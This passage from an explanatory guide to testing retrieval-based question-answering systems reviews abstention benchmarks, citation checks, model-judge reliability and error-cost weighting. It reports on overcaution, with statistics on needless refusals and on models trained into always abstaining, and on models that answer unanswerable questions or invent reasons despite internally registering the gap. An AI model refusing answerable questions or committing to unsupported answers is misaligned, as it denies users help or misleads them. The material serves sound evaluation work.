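A lack of knowledge doesn't explain all the results, though. The published scores imply that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol chose the right option about 58% of the time when it was available, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four answers. The model must have had some relevant information about many of the findings, yet it abstained on only 2.1% of questions when the right option was missing. Perhaps it often identified the most plausible option with low confidence. No experts reviewed the questions, so some may also be faulty.

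ArcticAbstain also shows the danger of combining the counts into one score. Wilcox and colleagues report an abstention F1 based on these two measures:

- precision = right abstentions / all abstentions
- recall = right abstentions / (right abstentions + all wrong answers in both versions)

A model that always abstains has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The best of the eight models, ChatGPT Astra, scored 0.62, so choosing a model by F1 alone would favor the one that never answers.

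### Removing one piece of evidence

In a document-grounded test, removing evidence is more useful than removing an answer option. Majmudar and Filatova did this in *Load-Bearing Context* (August 2026) with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver uses them to translate other sentences. They made two altered copies of each puzzle, one without a randomly chosen example and one without the example that seemed most important.

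A puzzle's most important example was defined as the one that the most questions depended on for a word found in no other example. In a puzzle about the Pali language, only one example contained *hoti*, meaning "is", and two questions needed it. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one essential example.

The instructions told three models to use only the examples and to write "N/A" if they could not answer a question. The models still rarely abstained on the 106 altered puzzles:

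| Model | Altered puzzles with abstention | Of these, puzzles it had answered in the original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 21 |

Of Claude's 21 new abstentions, 10 came after a random deletion and 11 after a targeted one. Claude was more cautious than the others, but its caution depended little on whether an essential example was missing.

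The models also kept giving right answers after evidence was removed from the puzzles. In a separate task, Gemini judged whether each altered puzzle was still solvable. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%. Some of these gains may be luck, because there was only one run per puzzle. The models may also have memorized published puzzles or worked out a missing word from similar words elsewhere.

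A tester who deletes sentences from company documents faces the same problem. If the fleet register no longer lists the *Sella*'s year of construction, a model may still be able to work it out from a newsletter about the ship's tenth anniversary in 2021. The tester should search the remaining text for other ways to infer the answer, and then use the no-document condition to check whether the model can already answer the question.

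### When the search returns too little

In a system with a search step, evidence can be missing because the search didn't retrieve it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible and definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

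Judging whether a document contains enough information to answer a question doesn't require an answer key, so a model can do it for new questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human label for 93% of 115 difficult examples.

Supplying documents made 2024 models less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this decline is desirable because the documents made more questions answerable. But when the documents were insufficient, the models still often answered incorrectly instead of abstaining.

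The models also gave right answers to between 35% and 62% of questions with insufficient text. Some were lucky guesses on yes/no questions or among a few candidates, and for others the model supplied a missing fact from memory. Blocking every answer with insufficient text would lose these right answers too. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of right answers by up to 2–10%, depending on the model.

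Correct answers that the document does not support still count as false commitments in a document-grounded test, but they are worth counting separately from wrong answers because they do less harm.

### Whether reasoning makes models answer too often

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets. The datasets cover most of the causes already described, as well as outdated information and matters of opinion. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in maths and science. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

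The way developers reward models in training may explain why models guess instead of abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing always scores higher on average than abstaining. If abstaining earns c points instead, a guess scores higher on average only when its chance of being right is greater than c.

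Several later studies support the finding. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models had a much larger gap between their ability to answer and their ability to abstain, and they abstained less reliably than people. Within the first quarter of their reasoning, they often detected that information was missing, but then carried on.

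Other research suggests that models can detect that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) found similar internal signals in ten small models, which still leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions.

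Training can make reasoning models better at abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with a penalty for continuing to reason after their reasoning had identified a gap. The share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained rose by 17.5 points on average, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, rewarded small models for abstaining on maths problems they could not solve. With a fixed reward for abstaining, training sometimes produced a model that always abstained. Such a model almost never tries to answer, so it gets almost no signal that answering could be rewarded. The researchers changed the training objective to keep that signal strong. They also let users choose how cautious the model should be. On AbstentionBench, the model's abstention F1 was 0.472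 at low caution and 0.677 at high caution, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary model of similar size.

The ArcticAbstain results are also evidence against a general rule about how reasoning affects abstention. All eight models ran with high reasoning effort, yet some almost never abstained and others abstained about half the time or more. A company therefore has to test the model and settings it plans to use.

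### When the flaw is inside a chain

A flaw is harder to notice when it affects only one step of a longer question. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) contains 889 unanswerable questions of two to five steps. It takes flawed questions from earlier datasets and uses links between Wikipedia articles to add sound steps before or after the flaw. The flaw is a false premise in 486 questions, an answer that nobody knows in 317 and missing details in 86.

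| Position of the flaw | Questions | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 216 | Which team is the most valuable in the league of Bo Jackson's current team? | Jackson retired in the 1990s. |
| Middle | 231 | What is the official language of the 2050 Olympics' host country? | Nobody knows the host. |
| End | 442 | Which country will host the 2050 edition of the contest that Cuba first entered in 1900? | The contest is the Olympics, but nobody knows the host. |

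(The Olympics question in the second row also begins with a clue that the model has to solve to identify the event.)

Ten models answered every question twice, once from memory and once with a tool that could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to eight times per question. To get credit, a model had to decline, ask for clarification or qualify its answer, and also give the right reason, so a vague "I don't know" didn't count.

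| Model | Correct refusals, no search | Correct refusals, search | Answered anyway, search | Used up its searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 32.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.5% | 18.7% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
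| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.1% | 15.6% | 32.5% | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

The best rate with search was 42.9%, and search lowered the rate for nine of the ten models. One way this can happen is that search returns facts that make a flawed question seem answerable. Without search, Kimi K2.5 correctly replied that Bo Jackson no longer plays. After seven searches, it found that he was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated the White Sox as his current team and answered the question.

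But with search, the share of questions that the models answered despite the flaw fell for eight of the ten. GLM-5.1's share dropped from 74.6% to 35.5%, though it also used up its searches on half of the questions without giving any reply. Xie and colleagues didn't ask for a final reply in those cases. Asking for one might produce more correct refusals or more invented answers.

The cause and position of the flaw made a large difference. This table shows the rates of correct refusal with search across the ten models:

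| Property | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 17.1% | 59.0% | 30.0% |
| Answer unknown to anyone | 11.0% | 27.4% | 16.8% |
| Underspecified question | 1.2% | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| Flaw at the start | 8.8% | 29.6% | 16.6% |
| Flaw in the middle | 3.5% | 31.2% | 11.2% |
| Flaw at the end | 19.5% | 55.4% | 32.2% |

A search can find a text that contradicts a false premise, but it is unlikely to find one stating that nobody knows an answer. For an underspecified question, a search may suggest a plausible reading, and the model then doesn't ask for clarification. Models had more trouble catching flaws in the middle of a question than flaws at the end, even though false premises made up 59% of the flaws in both groups. Models tend to go on to answer when the question continues after the flaw.

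A model can miss a false premise even when it comes at the end of a question. One question led to Isaac Newton and then asked for the release date of his first number-one pop hit. GPT-5.4's first search returned enough evidence to reveal the problem, but the model still gave the release date of a song by Olivia Newton-John.

The researchers measured these rates under unfavourable conditions, with thinking modes turned off and without telling the models they could abstain. Long reasoning therefore can't explain the poor results, but the results don't show how a model would do with reasoning turned on and clear instructions. In a check of 89 questions, 80 met the main quality criteria, so perhaps a tenth of the test is faulty.

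*HopRefusalBench* also has no answerable versions of its questions. Models must give the right reason for refusing, so a standard refusal won't score well, but a model that finds fault with every question still could. The test therefore doesn't measure how often its highest-scoring models would reject an answerable question.

### Correcting the premise and continuing

When asked about the supposed fall in passenger numbers, a model helps more by correcting the premise than by simply refusing to answer. Tests that reward only refusals would penalise that correction.

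*HopRefusalBench* accepts a correction, but not if the model then answers the question as though it were valid. One question asks which criteria "we" had to meet when adopting the euro instead of the pound, and how they relate to an interest-rate benchmark for sterling. Qwen3.5 took "we" to mean the United Kingdom, pointed out that the country had never adopted the euro, and then explained the criteria and the benchmark. The reply counted as a failure because the answer key required the model to ask who "we" are.

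Many users would probably have been satisfied with the answer, because the mention of the pound makes the United Kingdom a reasonable guess and the model corrected the false premise that followed from that guess. If judges often apply the rule this way, the very low scores on underspecified questions partly reflect a strict definition of success. The rule makes more sense when a wrong guess could do harm, for example if an engineer asks about "the ship" and the model picks the wrong one.

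A fairer rule looks at whether the rest of the reply depends on the flaw. For the question about why passenger numbers fell, it would work like this:

| Reply | Ruling |
|---|---|
| "They rose from 380,000 to 410,000. The documents don't give a reason." | Right, because it corrects the premise and invents nothing. |
| "The documents don't answer this." | Safe but incomplete, because the report contradicts the premise. |
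| "They rose from 380,000 to 410,000, thanks to lower fares." | A false commitment, because no document mentions fares. |
| "The reported figures show a rise, but the fall was probably due to bad weather." | A false commitment, because it explains a fall that never happened. |

The third reply corrects the premise but invents a reason, which a judge who checks only the correction would miss. The answer key should therefore list both the flaw and the facts that a good reply may add.

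### The cost of refusing too often

A test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions makes refusals look cheaper than they are, because most real questions usually have an answer. The cautious and bold models from the earlier example gave 151 and 148 right responses on the balanced test. Suppose that the ferry company's staff ask 1,000 questions, and the documents can't answer 50 of them. With the same error rates, the results would be:

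| Model | Right responses | Needless refusals | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | about 670 | 285 | about 46 |
| Bold | 866 | about 48 | about 87 |

The cautious model avoids about 41 bad answers but refuses about 237 more questions that it should have answered, or almost six for each bad answer avoided. That trade-off may be worthwhile for questions about safety inspections, where a mistake could be dangerous and staff can look up the rule themselves, but it makes little sense for questions about last year's passenger numbers.

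Needless refusals also make justified ones less useful. In this example, the cautious model refuses about 328 questions, and only about 43 of them have no answer in the documents. Staff would soon learn that "not in the documents" usually means the model missed the answer, and would search the documents themselves even when the refusal was correct.

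## Scoring the answers and finding the cause of a failure

If a system answers 55% of multi-hop questions correctly, the tester knows it is weak on them but not why. The search may have missed a passage, a distractor may have misled the model, or the model may have had all the facts and combined them wrongly. The tester needs to know the cause to choose a fix, because a better model won't help if the search never finds the needed passage. The model may also have answered some questions correctly from memory rather than from the documents.

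### Comparing three runs

Suppose a tester puts the same 100 multi-hop questions to a model three times, using the two control conditions and the full system:

| Run | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 30 |
| Gold passages only | 80 |
| Full system, with search | 55 |

The model gets 20 questions wrong even with the gold passages, so a better search is unlikely to help with them. Either the model can't combine the facts, or the question or its answer key is faulty. The full system gets 25 fewer right answers than the model with gold passages, which is the net loss from missed passages and distractors. Up to 30 of the full system's right answers may rest on memory or guesses, because the model got that many right without any documents.

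A fourth run can separate the causes of the 25-question loss. In this run, the model gets everything the search returned, plus any gold passages the search missed. If it answers 73 questions correctly, missing passages account for a net loss of 18, and distractors and the longer input account for the other 7.

These differences don't show which questions failed for which reason, because answers can change in both directions. All three rows of the next table fit totals of 80 with gold passages and 55 with the full system:

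| Right in both runs | Right only with gold passages | Right only with the full system | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| 45 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| 35 | 45 | 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the full system loses 45 answers that were correct in the gold-passage run and gains 20 others, and the model is capable of answering every question. A system can do better without the exact gold passages if the search finds a clearer statement of the same fact. Chance also affects the counts, because a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Repeating the gold-passage run shows how many answers change by chance.

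The 30 right answers from the no-document run are just as hard to assign. Distractors may make a model miss questions it answered correctly without documents, so the full system's 55 right answers could include anywhere from 0 to 30 of these. The tester should therefore save every answer and compare the runs question by question.

### Diagnosing each question

*Agentic AutoRAG*, from October 2026, automates part of this work. It tunes a search system by trying one configuration after another. After each trial, a language model diagnoses the failures to guide the choice of the next configuration. Each question comes with the exact sentences that the answer depends on, and the search counts as successful only if the retrieved text contains all of them. A wrong answer counts as a retrieval failure if any of these sentences is missing, and as a model failure otherwise.

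For the question about the evacuation slides on the Halden route's ship, the possible results are:

| Retrieved text | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contains all three facts | The system worked as planned. | The model combined the facts wrongly, or a distractor misled it. |
| Lacks at least one fact | The model used its memory, a guess or another passage with the same fact. | The search failed, though the model might have failed anyway. |

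A search should count as successful only if it returns every sentence marked as evidence for the answer. If one were enough, a search that returned the annual report but not the fleet register would count as a success even when the question needs both, and the tester would blame the model for a wrong answer. The rule can be too strict, because another document may contain the missing fact in different words. Adding the missing passage and asking the question again shows whether the search was the only problem.

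The diagnosis seems to have helped the tuning only a little. On new questions, a model judge accepted 82.5% of the tuned systems' answers for HotpotQA, 33.0% for MuSiQue and 79.0% for MultiHop-RAG, compared with 81.9%, 29.8% and 78.0% when the tuning was done without either the diagnosis or a list of model rankings and prices. The experiment removed both aids together, so their separate effects are unknown. Nobody compared the judge's verdicts with people's.

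When a company keeps its information in several databases, it also helps to record which ones the system consulted. RetailBridge, the test in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), scores this separately. GPT-5.4's F1 score for choosing sources fell from 0.757 on the simplest questions to 0.607 on the hardest multi-source questions. Its share of right answers fell much further, from 0.742 to 0.408, so the choice of sources explains only part of that decline.

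#### What search adds in each category

Comparing runs by category can show that search helps with some questions and hurts with others. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, generated questions from recent research papers. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B, an older model, on 863 questions about AI papers.

| Kind of question | No documents | With text search |
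|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 21.2% | 53.6% |
| Single-hop with a condition, such as a year | 20.3% | 67.6% |
| Multi-hop | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Difficult multi-hop | 17.7% | 29.3% |
| Open-ended | 46.0% | 85.1% |
| Counterfactual | 68.1% | 48.5% |

The rise in overall accuracy from 27% to 50% hides a drop on counterfactual questions, which change a method or condition from a paper and ask how the result would differ. The model did well on these questions without documents, even though the papers were newer than its training data. The expected answers consist of cautious reasoning, which a model can often produce from general knowledge.

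The drop may come from abstention. When Lin and colleagues supplied facts from a graph instead of text, the model often replied that it didn't know. If text search had the same effect, some of the answers behind the drop were reasonable responses to missing evidence. The gain on difficult multi-hop questions is also hard to interpret without a gold-passage run, because it could be small due to a poor search or a failure to combine facts.

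### ResearchQA

ResearchQA (Imran and Solanky, May 2026) scores citations separately from answers. It has 6,211 questions, each about one of 494 open-access papers in eight fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, the expected answers and the lists of supporting quotations. There are four types of question: lookup questions; multi-hop questions, which need at least two sections of the paper; adversarial questions, which have a false premise or no answer in the paper; and comprehension questions, which require the model to explain a passage, such as the paper's criticism of earlier work.

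A program calculates four scores from the quotations in each reply:

- citation accuracy = quotations found in the paper / all quotations
- section coverage = required sections cited / all required sections
- citation precision = quotations that match a listed passage / all quotations
- refusal score = 1 if the model refuses entirely or all its quotations are genuine, and 0 otherwise (adversarial questions only)

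For section coverage, the model has to cite every required section but can choose among several listed passages in each. If the ferry company's three documents were sections of a paper, an answer about the slides would score 0.67 for citing only the report and the register. Quoting a different listed sentence from the register wouldn't lower the score.

Before searching for a quotation, the program removes differences caused by extracting text from a PDF, such as hyphens at line breaks. Imran and Solanky decided against comparing meanings because that could accept an invented quotation on the right subject.

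A Gemini judge also compares each reply with the expected answer and rates its factual accuracy and completeness from 1 to 5. Each level has its own definition. For example, a 4 for accuracy means exactly one minor error.

Eight models answered the same sample of 100 questions:

| Model | Section coverage | Citation precision | Citation accuracy | Refusal | Factual accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
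| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.955 | 0.723 | 0.817 | 0.870 | 5.000 | 4.940 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.902 | 0.647 | 0.834 | 0.783 | 4.970 | 4.870 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.776 | 0.744 | 0.840 | 0.783 | 4.906 | 4.875 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.755 | 0.776 | 0.786 | 0.870 | 4.910 | 4.730 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.876 | 0.569 | 0.809 | 0.739 | 4.980 | 4.980 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.843 | 0.716 | 0.845 | 0.739 | 4.802 | 4.659 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.913 | 0.491 | 0.835 | 0.652 | 4.990 | 4.940 |
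| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.636 | 0.660 | 0.700 | 0.478 | 4.745 | 4.571 |

The judge's scores for factual accuracy all fall between 4.745 and 5, while the program's scores vary much more. The models may have been almost equally accurate, or the judge may have missed errors. A top score from the judge can mean little. In an earlier version of the test, the judge also rated whether the paper supported each answer, without seeing the paper, and gave every system 5.000. The researchers dropped that score.

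The models differed least on lookups, where every model scored at least 0.703 for citation accuracy and 4.829 for factual accuracy. They differed most on multi-hop questions, where section coverage ranged from 0.542 to 0.958, citation accuracy from 0.444 to 0.821 and completeness from 4 to 5. On adversarial questions, refusal scores ranged from 0.478 to 0.870. These scores are all multiples of 1/23, so the sample apparently included only 23 adversarial questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 is two questions.

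#### What the refusal score measures

A model can get full marks for refusal without refusing anything. The next table shows how the rule applies to the question of why passenger numbers on the Halden route fell in 2025.

| Reply | Refusal score | Better verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "They rose," with a genuine quotation of both figures | 1 | Right |
| "Bad weather kept passengers away," with a genuine quotation of the 2025 figure | 1 | False commitment |
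| "They rose," with one misquoted word | 0 | Right, with a faulty citation |

The score therefore measures whether the quotations in replies to adversarial questions are genuine. The judge partly checks whether the model accepts the false premise, because the expected answer identifies that premise and a model that accepts it should lose marks for factual accuracy. Factual accuracy marks on adversarial questions ranged from 4.478 to 5.

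The original rule had the opposite fault. It accepted only quotations from a short list, so a model could correct the premise with other genuine evidence and still fail. Replacing the rule raised refusal scores by roughly 65 percentage points without any change in the models' behaviour. Refusal scores from tests that use different rules are therefore not comparable.

#### Gemini's three roles

A Gemini model wrote the questions, a Gemini model graded the answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall. Imran and Solanky acknowledge that this could favour Gemini.

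The program scores answers without the judge, but some of its scores still depend on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the questions. Section coverage depends on the passages that Gemini 3.1 Pro listed, and the two Gemini models have the highest coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks only fifth on citation accuracy, which doesn't use the list. These results would be consistent with an advantage for Gemini models, but citation precision also uses the list, and the Gemini models rank third and last on it.

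All the models answered through Open Paper, a reading tool made by the same researchers, so the scores measure each model together with the tool, including how well the model follows the tool's citation format. Open Paper gives the original PDF to models that can read it and extracted text to the others, which may favour some models. In early trials without the tool, the strongest models gave answers of similar quality, but the published results don't include those trials. Experts also didn't check a representative sample of the questions.

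### Checking citations

*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) notes that an exact match between a quotation and the document shows where the words came from, but not whether they support the claim.

A simple text search can wrongly flag a quotation as invented when the quotation skips part of the source. For *GRACE* (2026), a dataset about Canadian law, a model often joined the opening of a legal provision to one of its subparagraphs and left out the text between them. *GRACE* therefore also accepts a quotation if each of its fragments appears in the law.

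This solution could let a model leave out words that change the meaning. A model could shorten "Evacuation slides on ships built before 2015 need inspection every six months" to "Evacuation slides ... need inspection every six months" and use it to support a false claim about the *Torun*. Both fragments appear in the source, but the missing words limit the rule to older ships, so somebody still has to compare the quotation with the claim.

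*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored the steps separately. The researchers gave 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and asked for an exact quotation after every claim. A program checked the quotations, and a model judge decided whether they supported every detail of each claim. For partly supported claims with an unsupported detail, the judge then looked for the missing evidence in the text the model had read. The table shows five of the models.

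| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported after the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy but quoted only the dose. Such omissions were common, and the wider search usually found the missing evidence, so Claude Opus 5's main fault was quoting too little rather than inventing medical advice. A clinician who reads only the quotation still can't confirm the claim.

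Judges can also accept a wrong citation because it is about the right subject. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) took real legal citations and changed either the case or only the page number. Given the cited text, 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases. In court opinions, they caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages.

Telling the models to check the cited page helped them catch wrong pages but also made them reject more valid citations. With the ordinary instructions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of wrong pages in court opinions and rejected 34.9% of valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and rejected 4.1%. The true detection rates may be somewhat higher, because legal analysts agreed with the test's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

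A tester can try the same thing on a judge before relying on it, for example by attaching the Marsund route's passenger figure to a claim about the Halden route and checking whether the judge flags the error.

### How reliable model judges are

A judge's average score can match people's even when it disagrees with them about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), people and a GPT-5.4 judge rated a student policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2. When they rated whether the retrieved text supported the answers, people averaged 1.632 and the judge 1.667, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.40. For correctness, the judge's average was higher than people's (1.442 against 1.240), and kappa was only 0.14.

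Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all answers should get the same label. In one of Verma's checks, three analysts agreed on 80% of the citations but had a kappa of −0.07. Raw agreement and kappa are best reported together.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges at deciding whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. GPT-4o and the human judges chose the same label for only 56% of 6,742 pairs, and GPT-4o chose "no support" about half as often as the humans did. Yet they ranked the 45 competing systems similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79. A model judge may therefore be good enough to rank systems but too lenient to measure how often a system makes unsupported claims.

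Human labels are also imperfect. When another person rechecked 537 of the pairs, their labels agreed more with GPT-4o's (kappa 0.27) than with the first person's (kappa 0.07).

Clear definitions seem to help judges agree with annotators. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' study reached kappas of 0.81 and 0.86 with two annotators on 70 claims, about as high as the annotators' agreement with each other. Both annotators were among the researchers, so they knew the definitions unusually well. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), agreement on whether sources supported claims ranged from 80% to 95%, depending on the judge and the annotator.

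The choice of judge can change the results. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on whether source documents supported the sentences of a summary. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the least accurate disagreed on up to 29%. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two people's scores were almost identical, but two model judges' scores were within 0.10 of each other on only 66% of answers. A tester who switches judges should therefore regrade the old answers.

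Judges also make mistakes about abstention. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a judge and a person agreed on 84 of 100 replies to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the other 16, the judge labeled the reply an abstention and the person didn't. Errors in this direction make the measured false commitment rate too low.

#### Correcting for a judge's errors

If people have labeled a sample of answers, the tester can estimate how the judge's errors affect a score. Let a be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

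- observed score = true score × a + (1 − true score) × b
- true score = (observed score − b) / (a − b)

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.20, a system whose true score is 60% appears to score 65%, and one whose true score is 90% appears to score 87.5%. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 22.5. The correction works only if the judge errs at the same rates for every system, so the sample should include answers from each model and category. People should also label the answers before seeing the judge's verdicts, which might influence them.

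#### Judges and their own model family

A judge's errors may differ between systems if it favours its own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested for this bias by having judges from four families of open models choose between pairs of answers. It compared the support a family's answers got from their own family's judge with the support they got from the other judges, since a judge may choose its own family's answers simply because they are better. In all four families, the family's own judge supported its answers more often, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

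These were older models, and the effect may not be universal. *CAREBench* (2026), which used newer models to grade answers about child safety, found no strong pattern of this kind.

Using several judges from different model families can reduce the problem. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models. On questions from Natural Questions, the panel's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725, so better instructions produced much of the same improvement.

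### Which score to use for each category

For short answers, a program is cheap and consistent, but it may reject correct answers in an unexpected form, as in FanOutQA. In the tests by Verga and colleagues, simple text matching agreed with people less than the panel did on all three datasets, with kappas of 0.65 to 0.83. On RetailBridge's simplest questions, a rule-based score and a model judge gave GPT-5.4 similar results, 0.700 and 0.742, but on the hardest questions with several sources they gave 0.202 and 0.408. A sensible compromise is for the program to accept clear matches and send the other answers to a judge.

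| Category | Main score | Method | Also report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Reversed pairs with both answers right | Program | Right answers with a passage that settles the question |
| Single-fact | Right answers | Program, then a judge for unclear cases | Right answers with a supporting quotation |
| Multi-hop | Right answers that cite every required fact | Program for the quotations, judge for their support | Right answers with incomplete citations |
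| Summary | Coverage of key points, and support for claims | Judge that sees the documents and checks one claim at a time | Both scores separately |
| Unanswerable | False commitment rate | Judge, with people checking a sample | False abstention rate on answerable twins |
| False-premise | Replies that correct the premise and invent nothing | Judge that sees the documents and a description of the flaw | Refusals that don't explain the flaw |

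An answer to a multi-hop question may be correct even if its citations are incomplete, so it belongs in a separate count from wrong answers. The same applies when the model corrects the premise of a false-premise question but misquotes the document.

The tester should store each reply with its retrieved passages, quotations and verdicts. If a scoring rule turns out to be faulty, as the original refusal rule in ResearchQA did, the tester can rescore the old replies without rerunning the models.

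## Using category scores to choose a model

Few models lead in every category. When Imran and Solanky compared eight models on ResearchQA, four of them came top on at least one score. A buyer still has to pick one, and the usual shortcut is to average the category scores. The winner may then depend on how much each category counts, as with these two invented models:

| Category | Model A | Model B | Equal weights | Ferry company's weights |
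|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Single-fact | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Multi-hop | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Summary | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Unanswerable | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **Weighted average** | | | **A 0.842, B 0.836** | **A 0.772, B 0.870** |

With equal weights, A is slightly ahead. The last column weights each category by how often the ferry company's staff ask that kind of question, and there B is well ahead. Equal weights suit only a company whose staff ask as many unanswerable questions as multi-hop ones.

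A test's overall accuracy is also a weighted average of its category scores. Each category's weight is its share of the questions, so doubling the number of multi-hop questions can change how the models rank.

### What each error costs

Frequency matters, but so do the consequences of each error. A needless abstention means an employee loses a few minutes looking up the answer, while an invented inspection interval may mean a ship sails with faulty slides. Ordinary accuracy counts both errors equally, even though the systems tested in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) differed most in abstention.

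To include costs, let a needless abstention cost 1 and a false commitment cost c. Assume for now that every error on an answerable question is an abstention. With the ferry company's weights, 2,000 questions would produce these errors:

| Model | Needless abstentions | False commitments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 446 | 10 | 446 + 10c |
| B | 215 | 45 | 215 + 45c |

The totals are equal when 231 = 35c, or c = 6.6. B is the better choice if a false commitment is less than 6.6 times as bad as a needless abstention, and A is better if it is more than 6.6 times as bad.

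The break-even point also depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. The next table keeps the other categories in the same proportions to each other.

| Cost of a false commitment | A is better if unanswerable questions exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 6.5% |
| 10 | 3.4% |

A company rarely knows this share exactly. If 10 of 200 logged questions were unanswerable, the true share could plausibly be from 2.7% to 9%. The break-even cost would then range from about 12 at the lowest share to about 3.5 at the highest.

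The assumption about abstentions matters even more. If 10% of both models' errors on answerable questions are wrong answers, which carry the same penalty as false commitments, the break-even penalty rises from 6.6 to 17.5. Above about 15%, B makes fewer errors of both kinds and is the better choice whatever the penalty. To choose between the models, the tester therefore needs to know how many errors were wrong answers and how many were abstentions, as well as the accuracy scores.

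### How many questions a comparison needs

A score from a limited number of questions has a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a score p on n questions, each marked right or wrong:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it.

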